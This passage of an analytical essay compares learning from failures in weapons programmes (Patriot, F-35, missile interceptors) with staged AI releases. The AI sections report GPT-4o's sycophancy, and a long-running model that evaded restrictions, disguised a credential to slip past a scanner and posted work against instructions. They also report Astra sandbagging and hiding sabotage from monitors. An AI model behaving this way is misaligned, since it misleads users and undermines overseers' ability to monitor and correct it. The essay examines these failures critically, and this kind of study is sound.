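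The F-35's maintenance tracking system can't log these resets automatically. They enter the records only if pilots mention them after landing, and pilots have historically under-reported them. As a result, the aircraft's reliability figures don't accurately reflect how unstable its mission systems are. The test office doesn't explain the under-reporting, but perhaps pilots consider a reset that works too minor to mention.

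If pilots reported only one reset in five, the average time between resets would look five times as long as it was. A drop in reporting could do more damage, because it would look like progress. If pilots grew used to resets and went from reporting half of them to reporting a quarter, the recorded rate would halve without any improvement in the aircraft, and the decline would appear on a reliability growth curve as if the engineers had achieved it.

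By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 812 F-35s, enough that they should be able to learn about even fairly rare faults. Pilots already bear the risk of those faults, but the services lose much of the information they could gain from them.

DOT&E wants the aircraft itself to detect each reset and add it to the maintenance records. This would raise *q* to nearly one for this fault without any extra flights. The office had made the same recommendation in its reports for the three previous years.

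### Automatic reversal in ordinary software

Companies that run online services can measure every use, so they often don't wait for complaints. They commonly start with an A/B test, which gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that makes this comparison every hour and withdraws the new version if an important measure gets significantly worse. The system uses a sequential test, a statistical method designed for repeated checks, because checking an ordinary test every hour would eventually produce a false alarm by chance.

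The paper also compares three rules for deciding how quickly to widen a release. The rule based on estimated risk reached a final result soonest on average. The other two, based on time and statistical power, didn't control risk consistently.

This works well if the fault shows up in a number the company already tracks, such as crashes or failed payments. But *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) points out that automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which is often not readily available for an AI model. A chatbot that gives bad advice may respond just as quickly as one that gives good advice, and the user may come back just as often.

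### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of good answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

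The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI then put the new version through its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

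The company had to choose between its measurements and the testers' unease. It went with the measurements, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

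OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the fault and roughly two more to remove the update. That is fast for a fix, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the fault.

The A/B test was a small first stage, as the theory of staged release recommends, but it failed because it measured approval, and training had made the model better at winning approval. A user who enjoyed the flattery would have recorded the fault as an improvement. For those users *q* was close to zero, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong answer.

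The full release exposed the fault quickly, probably because *q* rose with the number of users. Someone in a small A/B test usually doesn't know they have a new model, so they have no reason to blame an update for odd praise. After the full release, people could compare conversations and see that the same thing was happening to everyone. OpenAI could have made this easier by announcing the update, but it didn't because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

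OpenAI concluded that real use helps it notice subtle problems that its tests miss. This is true in general, but a test for flattery before the release could probably have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

The other lessons are more convincing. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers know they have a new version, so they should be more likely to report something strange. But people who enjoy trying new models may not react to flattery as other users do.

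### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI used a smaller first stage in 2026, when it limited a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision to its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable on its own, but the steps together led to something nobody would have approved.

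OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to keep following them. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it until the user reviews what the model is doing. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. It restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

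This is much closer to Boeing's method than the GPT-4o release was. The first users worked for OpenAI, which monitored what the model did and paused it while making corrections. Because few people depended on the model, pausing it disrupted far less work than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people would.

The evidence that the safeguards work is still limited. OpenAI recreated situations from the same period of use that had shown its engineers what to guard against, so the exercise revealed little about new kinds of failure. The company also doesn't say how many people used the model or how often the monitor stopped it.

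Limiting the number of users is less effective at limiting exposure when a system can act on its own, because exposure then also depends on what the system can reach. In one case, the model posted its work on a public website against instructions, and outsiders copied it before OpenAI took it down. In another, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which the agents had no customers.

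### Restricted access to Astra

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could use it for. It rated the model as Critical in cybersecurity because Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, part of the company's programme for people who defend computer systems.

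Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Everyone else gets a more limited version. For example, it can review code for security flaws but won't write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI released even the limited version in stages, though quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a few organisations in the Daybreak programme received it on 3 September 2026, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days".

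A stage that lasts only days can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose the first organisations ran 10,000 tasks a day for five days and reported no failures. If they would have reported every failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 17,000. If they would have reported only one failure in ten, the limit is ten times higher, about one in 1,700.

OpenAI can detect some failures without those reports because it monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can also automatically stop actions that seem unauthorised. This monitoring can raise *q* for failures that users would not notice or mention. But OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

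Vetted testers can show whether the model stays within the limits they set and whether it is useful to defenders. Their clean record is little evidence of how well the safeguards would resist criminals. Giving only these testers access reduces the danger directly, by keeping the model's most dangerous abilities away from others, but it yields less information about misuse than an open release would.

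OpenAI followed Astra in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a few approved customers would have it at first, because of fears of misuse. During early access, the security company Dragos tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing equipment that protects electrical circuits. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests.

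The Daybreak programme has meanwhile grown. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. OpenAI has not published a standard of evidence the programme must meet before each expansion, so outsiders can't tell whether good results or customer demand determines how fast it grows.

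Limiting access can also harm the people who have to wait for it. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Attackers can download other companies' models and use them with the safeguards removed. The complaint has some force, since a flaw that a defender could have found with the restricted model stays open until someone else finds it. But wider access would also give attackers more chances to obtain the model, so whether to widen it depends on how much better the model is than those attackers already have.

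A staged release also depends on keeping the system within the first group. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked the weights after 12 days. The leak ended the stage whether or not the company had learned what it needed.

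### Slow, private and concealed harms

Some harms appear only after a short release stage has ended. Suppose a system fails 100 times a day, and each failure does damage that nobody can see for 90 days. Even if people then report every case, the system will have failed 9,000 times before the first complaint. A release 100 times as large would have failed 900,000 times. Adding users doesn't reveal these harms sooner, because a million people using a chatbot for a week can't show what it does to someone who relies on it for a year. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

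The GPT-4o update may have done some harm of this kind. OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its concerns about the update included emotional over-reliance, which can develop gradually and would be hard to see in two days of data. OpenAI stopped new flattery by restoring the old model, but it could not learn from the rollback what had happened to people who had already acted on bad advice.

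Many of these people would never have complained. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise for a delusion has no reason to press the thumbs-down button, and the conversation is private, so friends may notice only a change in behaviour. Georgetown Law published its *Tech Brief* on the episode in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". A journalist can report such cases only after somebody has connected the person's troubles with the chatbot and decided to talk about them. Third parties are even less likely to report a failure, because they may not know that an AI system was involved.

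People who misuse a system will usually try to hide it. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards during a limited release has good reason to keep quiet until the company gives more people access. An enemy who learns how to jam a new drone may wait to use the technique until an army depends on the drone. In both cases, the weakness stays out of the early record because someone is deliberately hiding it, so a longer first stage may not reveal it.

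Monitoring, the usual safeguard against concealment, can miss what a model itself conceals. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

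These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning. Until it has them, a drop in alerts could mean either that the model is behaving better or that the monitors are catching less.

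## How long fixes take and whether they hold

People remain exposed to a known fault until a fix reaches them. Engineers have to find the cause, then make, check and deliver the fix. It may solve only part of the problem, or break something that worked before.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire, because its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. The Army had received data on the fault two weeks earlier, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

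Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, where it would run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf it guarded fixed sites against missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft, and some crews left it on for days.

The Patriot's computer tracked a Scud by predicting where it would be at the next radar scan and checking only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it last started up. It multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds.

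The computer scientist Robert Skeel traced the error to that multiplication in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, like one third in decimal, and the computer kept only the first 23 digits after the point. This made its value for 0.1 too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. The computer's time therefore fell further behind the longer it ran. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it was behind by

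360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours since last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts GAO calculated imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere in its report, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours, so the last shift is far too large at either speed.

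American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Alabama office that maintained the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, at 2.5 percent an hour, which gives the limit of 20 hours. The Army did not do this calculation at the time. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run the system continuously for eight hours or more.

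They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours by the time of the attack, so its crew must have last restarted it on about the day of the warning, or earlier.

Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have lost less than five minutes a day and kept the shift to about 20 percent. The Army could have sent the instruction to do this by message on 11 February. The corrected software took five days to write and release and another ten to arrive, because officials had to arrange air and ground transport during a war.

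The fault may have come from an earlier fix. Skeel noticed that the explanation was incomplete, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If the computer makes the same error in both times, the error nearly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For pulses one second apart, the interval is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

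According to Skeel, further inquiries showed that programmers had added a more accurate way to convert the time so that the system could cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second. Skeel doesn't name his source and GAO's report doesn't mention this, but his account explains why such a small rounding error mattered.

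After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that running the system for long periods caused no other problems. A similar test beforehand could have found the clock error in a day, if anyone had expected crews to leave the system on. Fixing the error might not have saved the barracks, though. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Thirteen iterations of F-35 software

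The Patriot's programmers changed its software six times during the war. The F-35 program has made more than six attempts at a single release. In March 2026, DOT&E described the software as having spent nearly four years in a "fly-fix-fly" cycle.

Most F-35s carry a set of computers called Technology Refresh 2, or TR-2, and newer ones carry TR-3. The programme writes separate software for each. It plans how many test iterations each version will need before release to squadrons, and the last three TR-2 versions all needed more than planned.

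| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | None by the end of September 2025 |
| Time from first developmental flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | Over 45 months |
| All planned capabilities? | Yes | No | No |

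The programme released 30R07 in the month it had promised, but without all the planned content. The next version, 30R08, missed its date even though it will also include less than planned. The plan allowed 15 months between 30R08's first developmental flight and its release.

The operational test team stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of severe deficiencies and poor stability. It resumed limited testing that October and began the full trials only in September 2025. In fiscal year 2025, the team wrote 17 deficiency reports on the software, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the test office took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

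Regressions can lengthen a project far more than their number suggests. Suppose engineers start with *N* faults and each repair introduces *f* new ones on average. Repairing those creates *f* × *f* more for each original fault, and so on, so the total number of repairs is

N + N*f* + N*f*² + … = N / (1 − *f*)

If software starts with 100 faults and one repair in five introduces a new one, engineers need 125 repairs to remove them all. If four repairs in five introduce one, they need 500. If every repair does, they never finish, however quickly they work.

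The published figures don't show how often F-35 repairs cause new faults, and the delays have other causes. The programme has moved most of its development aircraft to TR-3, so the operational testers have spent much of their time helping the developers find faults in the TR-2 software. That gets the faults repaired sooner, but it leaves less time to find out whether the finished product works in combat. The testers did find the latest iteration more stable than earlier ones.

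The programme planned to begin the move to TR-3 by running existing functions on better computers, but problems with the new hardware and software forced it to put finished jets into storage. To stabilise the new system, it wrote a reduced version of the software that switched off some combat functions that were already in use on TR-2 jets. The programme office, the services and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, then agreed that the services would start accepting the aircraft with this version.

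By the end of September 2025 the programme had delivered 158 TR-3 jets, but none delivered to the US services was ready for combat. There is a reasonable argument for accepting them, since pilots and mechanics can presumably learn more from a limited jet than from one in storage, and switching off an unreliable function is safer than letting a pilot depend on it. But the services also accepted jets that couldn't yet do what they had bought them for, before anyone had completed a full operational test of the new configuration.

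The Pentagon had approved full-rate production in March 2024, a month after the testers stopped work on 30R08. The operational tests behind that decision had ended in September 2023, and at least the simulator tests used an earlier version of the software. An aircraft goes through this approval only once, but its software keeps changing for as long as it flies.

### Missile interceptors on a deadline

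Hardware already in the field is even harder to fix. The US built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system to stop a small number of long-range missiles from countries such as North Korea. Its interceptors are in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, which separates in space and steers into the incoming warhead.

In 2002 the president ordered the Pentagon to deploy a first set of missile defenses by 2004. The Missile Defense Agency met the deadline by developing, testing, producing and fielding the system at the same time, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012). The agency put the first interceptors in silos in 2004, two years before that version first hit a target in a test. Its director told Congress in 2011 that it had fielded interceptors "more akin to prototypes" than to production missiles.

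In 2004 the agency also committed to producing a second version, the CE-II, before it had finished developing the first. The CE-II failed its first flight test in January 2010 because workers had left out a lockwire, a small wire that holds a part in place. It failed again that December because of a design flaw in its inertial measurement unit, the instrument that senses the vehicle's own motion. The agency had received 12 CE-IIs when it halted deliveries in 2011. It had used two in the failed tests and expected to pay about $18 million to retrofit each of the other 10.

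The cost of confirming by flight tests that the CE-II worked rose from $236 million, for the first test, to $976 million. The increase covered $240 million to repeat the test, $91 million to review the failures, and $410 million for two further tests to check the redesign. The total excludes development and retrofit costs. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2015) put the cost of demonstrating the CE-II at $1.98 billion, though that figure may not cover the same items as the $976 million.

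Concurrency probably didn't cause most of the increase in test costs. The design would have failed in flight even if the agency had not yet ordered any interceptors for service, and the agency would still have had to review the failures and test again. Concurrency added the cost of taking finished interceptors apart and interrupting production, and it meant depending on weapons with known flaws in the meantime.

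The investigators concluded that ground tests could not reproduce the conditions in which the kill vehicle operates. That is a strong argument for early flight tests, but it does little to justify early fielding, because an interceptor in a silo doesn't fly. Crews can learn about maintenance and procedures from a fielded interceptor, but not whether it will hit a warhead. Fly-fix-fly depends on use to find faults, and here nearly all the information came from tests that cost more than $200 million each. The agency could have run those tests before filling the silos.

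Early fielding also made the flight tests harder to interpret. The agency kept changing the design during production, so even interceptors of the same version differed. The test office complained that these differences made it harder to assess how the fielded interceptors would perform. A successful test of one configuration may not predict how interceptors with a different configuration will perform.

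A CE-II first hit its target in June 2014 (Pellerin 2014, *Syring*), about ten years after the decision to produce it. In 2015, GAO criticised the agency for putting producing new interceptors ahead of repairing those already deployed. The defence secretary had promised in 2013 to increase the number deployed from 30 to 44 by the end of 2017, and repairing an interceptor does not add to that number.

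There are still serious reasons to field a weapon early. An enemy can attack before a defence is ready, and a weapon that sometimes works is better than none if nobody relies on it too much. GAO lists other reasons officials give for concurrency, such as keeping skilled workers employed and fielding technology before it becomes obsolete. In an early audit, covering 2005, GAO found that the accelerated programme had fielded missile defences faster than planned, though in smaller numbers and for about $1 billion more than its cost goal.

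Firing several interceptors at one missile can also compensate for unreliable ones. If each has an even chance of hitting and their failures are independent, four will stop a warhead 94 percent of the time. But a design flaw can make all four miss for the same reason. The CE-II's second failure, caused by a design flaw, is therefore more worrying than its first, caused by a missing wire that may affect only one interceptor.

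The agency tried to replace the troublesome kill vehicles with a new design. It first planned to flight-test the design before making production decisions, according to *Missile Defense* (Chaplain, 2020). But when North Korea's missiles improved, the agency overlapped development with production and cut the number of tests. The Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019 after spending $1.2 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*.

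GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) attributes the cancellation mainly to fundamental design problems rather than to the overlap. Experts had repeatedly warned the agency and its contractors about these problems. The agency replied that it had actively managed the risks until it became clear that the contractor could not solve them.

By then the Pentagon had spent about $53 billion on the whole system over 25 years. GAO acknowledged that the agency had made the interceptors more reliable and had demonstrated some of their capabilities in tests. But the test office had been reporting for more than a decade that it lacked the data to quantify how well the system would work.

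### What a fix changes in a model

A company can correct an AI model much faster than an army can retrofit an interceptor, though the company may understand less about the correction's effects. The fastest fix is usually to change the system prompt, as OpenAI did first when GPT-4o began to flatter people. New instructions can take effect within minutes, but the model may not follow them in every conversation, and they don't remove the tendency they were written to correct.

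A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It doesn't change the model, so it can't make the model worse at mathematics, but it also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose people send a model 1.2 billion requests a week and one in 100,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless ones would stop about 11,900 harmful requests and 1.2 million harmless ones a week. The company would then be under pressure to loosen the filter, which would let more harmful requests through.

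Engineers retrain a model by giving it examples of the behaviour they want or rewarding better answers, which adjusts its parameters. The same parameters help produce answers on many other subjects, so a correction can change those too. A model trained to refuse questions about killing people may start to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer. GPT-4o's flattery was also a regression, caused by training changes that had each looked like an improvement.

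Retraining can also correct too little. If every training example asks a dangerous question directly, the model may learn to refuse the direct question but still answer it as part of a story. Engineers can't tell from a test with similar examples whether the model has learned the rule or only the examples. The Patriot's programmers could have searched the code for every place that converted the time, but nobody can list every situation in which a model might repeat a fault.

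A rollback avoids both problems by restoring a version whose behaviour the company already knows. It also removes the update's improvements and brings back any faults the update had corrected. A rollback works only for faults the update introduced, so it doesn't help if somebody finds a way past the safeguards that also works on the previous model.

Hosted models have their clearest advantage over the Patriot in delivering fixes. When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can give every user the corrected version without waiting for transport or asking a crew to install it. A bad correction spreads just as easily, so the company has good reason to release each correction to a small group first, even when it is in a hurry.

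A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. It can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. Honest users may update for the same reason a Patriot crew would have wanted the new software. Someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old version, and anyone with the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Withdrawing the download prevents some new copies, but people who already have the files can pass them on.

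### Patching symptoms

In 2026 OpenAI paused the long-running model that kept looking for ways around restrictions. It restored access after retraining the model to remember instructions and adding new tests and a monitor. In July the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause and its candour, but he thought the fixes didn't address the main problem.

In his view, developers can learn from repeated releases if they trace each failure to its underlying cause. If they just patch one incident after another, they are "sitting on a time bomb". He found it hard to believe that the model had got around restrictions because it forgot them. He thought it put finishing the task ahead of both its instructions and what the user obviously wanted, and that a smarter model with the same priorities would find new ways around the restrictions once engineers blocked the old ones.

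One of the incidents supports him. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it. It then disguised a login credential, and its written reasoning said this was to keep the scanner from recognising it. The model was deliberately evading the restriction, not forgetting it. Engineers could improve the scanner, but that would not make the model less willing to look for another disguise.

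Treating a symptom is sometimes enough. Restarting the Patriot every eight hours would have left the faulty code in place, but it would have worked for as long as crews kept doing it, because the clock could not change its behavior in response. A patch is much less dependable when the system can adapt to it.

OpenAI claims to have done more than block individual loopholes. It reports that when its models did better on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in actual use. If that is right, the tests measured something more general than the original incidents. But OpenAI published no figures and did not say how closely the later situations resembled those in the tests.

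The dispute involves two rates: the share of tasks in which a model attempts something forbidden (*a*) and the share of those attempts that the safeguards miss (*m*). Forbidden actions succeed in *a* × *m* of all tasks. If the model makes an attempt in one task in 1,000 and the safeguards miss one attempt in 100, a forbidden action succeeds in one task in 100,000. If a more capable model makes attempts just as often but the safeguards miss one in 10, the rate rises to one task in 10,000.

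Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had mainly reduced *m*, the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards miss. After recreating some of the old situations, OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught more of these actions, but he had hoped to hear that the model now rarely attempted them. He may be underestimating the retraining, since OpenAI mentioned better memory for instructions only as an example of what it had done. But a company that wants to show it has corrected a model's behaviour also needs to publish *a*, the rate at which the model attempts such actions.

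OpenAI later measured attempts in its simulated coding tasks and found fewer with GPT-6 Astra than with the previous model. This suggests that a company can reduce the attempts themselves, at least for one safeguard. It is weaker evidence about restrictions the simulation did not include.

Mowshowitz also worried that training against the incidents could teach a model to hide its behaviour. The incidents were useful partly because the model openly described its actions. If training discourages the descriptions more than the actions, both the measured *a* and the number of alerts will fall while the real *a* stays the same. He suggested that if incidents are frequent, it might be right to abandon the training run and start again, though he admitted that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

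Engineers could better test whether a fix has worked by retraining the model on half of the incidents and testing it on the other half, with different tools and restrictions in each. If the model improved only on the half it was trained on, it would have learned only fixes for those particular incidents. The engineers would have to repeat the test on every later version to find out whether the improvement lasts, because training for another purpose can undo it. The F-35's testers similarly found that functions that had worked in one version failed in the next.

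The safeguards need repeated testing too. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less, while trying not to weaken it. Reducing false alarms can also raise *m*, so the quiet weeks under the more cautious settings are weaker evidence about the looser ones.

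## Failures that cannot be corrected afterwards

Fixing a fault does not undo the failure that revealed it. This hardly matters with a foam drone, because improving the next hundred flights is worth losing one drone. With a nuclear missile, the first failure could do more harm than all the later failures the fix prevents.

### Atlas F and system safety

In the 1950s the US Air Force developed the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles without making anyone responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each designer, manager and engineer looked after the reliability of his own part. *An Introduction to System Safety*, by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, reports that as a result, four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests in their first eighteen months of service.

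Leveson writes that the Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Many problems had gone unnoticed because they lay in the interactions between components, while everyone was checking individual components. A missile with 100 main components has 4,950 pairs of them. If one pair in 500 interacts dangerously, the missile has about ten such faults, and engineers who wait for use to reveal them will discover each one through an explosion.

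The Minuteman missile was the first weapon for which the Air Force wrote a formal safety programme into the contract. In this new discipline, called *system safety*, engineers look for hazards while designing a system, then remove or control them. In one technique, the fault tree, they start from a disaster, such as a launch that nobody ordered, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The 1969 standard MIL-STD-882 extended system safety to the other services, and NASA borrowed heavily from the military programmes after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

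Leveson gives no accident figures for Minuteman to compare with the four Atlas explosions. The comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews did not have to pump volatile liquids into a missile underground. But removing a hazard from the design, as solid fuel did, is a recommended practice in system safety.

The consequences of failure were only part of the reason for the change. Leveson points out that nuclear power and commercial aviation introduced new technology slowly, which gave engineers time to learn from experience. Missile builders kept adopting unproven technology and had few chances to test it. They still learned from accidents, but they could not assume that past accidents had revealed the hazards they needed to know about.

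### Nuclear command systems

Leveson applies the same reasoning to nuclear command, control and communications, the equipment governments use to detect an attack and order a launch. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she notes that these systems have produced a few false alarms in 50 years but no losses. She mostly credits very conservative engineering, though luck and the judgement of individual officers may also have contributed.

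Her best example is the protection of bombs against accidental detonation, which relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the signal to arm the bomb is unlike anything a fire or short circuit would produce. Inoperability means that in an accident, a part the bomb needs will stop working before the isolation fails.

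Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland without causing a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, even after 30 such accidents, the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next one could still be as high as 10 percent, so the record alone is not enough grounds for confidence. Simple devices provide better grounds, because engineers can inspect them and work out what each will do in a fire.

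Leveson wants to keep nuclear command simple in the same way. She would use hardware wherever engineers can verify it better than software, and prohibit AI, which she thinks nobody can make trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future. She also doubts that a team must build something before it can find out what to build, even for phone apps, and calls the idea "patently false" for safety-critical systems. Her counterexample is the Space Shuttle's flight software. Its developers specified the requirements in detail before they wrote any code, and it had very few errors in flight.

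Leveson's argument doesn't rule out letting operators try a mock-up that has no link to a weapon, and what happened on the Vincennes is a good reason to let them. It is also consistent with Boehm's example, in which his company, TRW, saved $70 million by trying a prototype on users before fielding anything.

Leveson values simplicity so much because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended. She describes a Navy pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front of him and firing a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead, following a rule that apparently nobody involved knew about.

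Engineers can find some of these interactions before use. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency, which was then fielding interceptors before their flight tests, tried Leveson's STPA method on its missile defence system. In STPA, analysts identify when each command in the system would be dangerous to give, and then how it could come to be given then. They have published examples using a fictional system that resembles the real one.

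One of these commands, "Fire Enable", tells a launcher to accept targets. The computer sends it when an operator has given permission to fire and the system has at least one active track (a possible target). Operators can choose what makes a track inactive, such as a confirmed interception or a long silence from the radar. If they deselect every option, old tracks stay active indefinitely. An operator who then gives permission by mistake will ready the launcher even with no target in the sky. A crew could work for years without encountering this combination, and testing each component separately would not reveal it.

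The analysts' list of hazards doesn't show how many they missed. Leveson says that engineers now build systems whose behaviour they can't fully anticipate before use. She also concedes that it won't be possible to keep software out of critical nuclear functions in future. Her advice is therefore clearest for functions that engineers can still keep simple. They could use STPA to examine which commands an AI model may send to other equipment, but not to predict when the model will send a bad one.

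### Whether a warning comes first

Developers can learn about a disaster without having one if the same fault causes smaller failures first. Suppose a fault produces noticeable warnings at an average rate of *w* a year and disasters at a rate of *d*. If both occur at random, then

chance that a warning comes first = *w* / (*w* + *d*)

If a fault produces 99 warnings for every disaster, the chance that a warning comes first is 99 percent. In a system with 20 such faults, the chance that every fault produces a warning before it causes a disaster is 82 percent. If people notice only one warning in ten, the chance that they notice one in time drops to 91 percent for a single fault and about 15 percent for all 20. These figures assume that engineers understand each warning and remove the fault before anything else happens.

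Much of the dispute over iterative deployment is about whether AI will give such warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the idea of a "first critical try". The first time people run an AI system capable of killing everyone, he argues, they must already have aligned it correctly, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. They can practise repeatedly on weaker systems, but those systems lack the capabilities that make the stronger one dangerous, so a method that works on them may fail on it.

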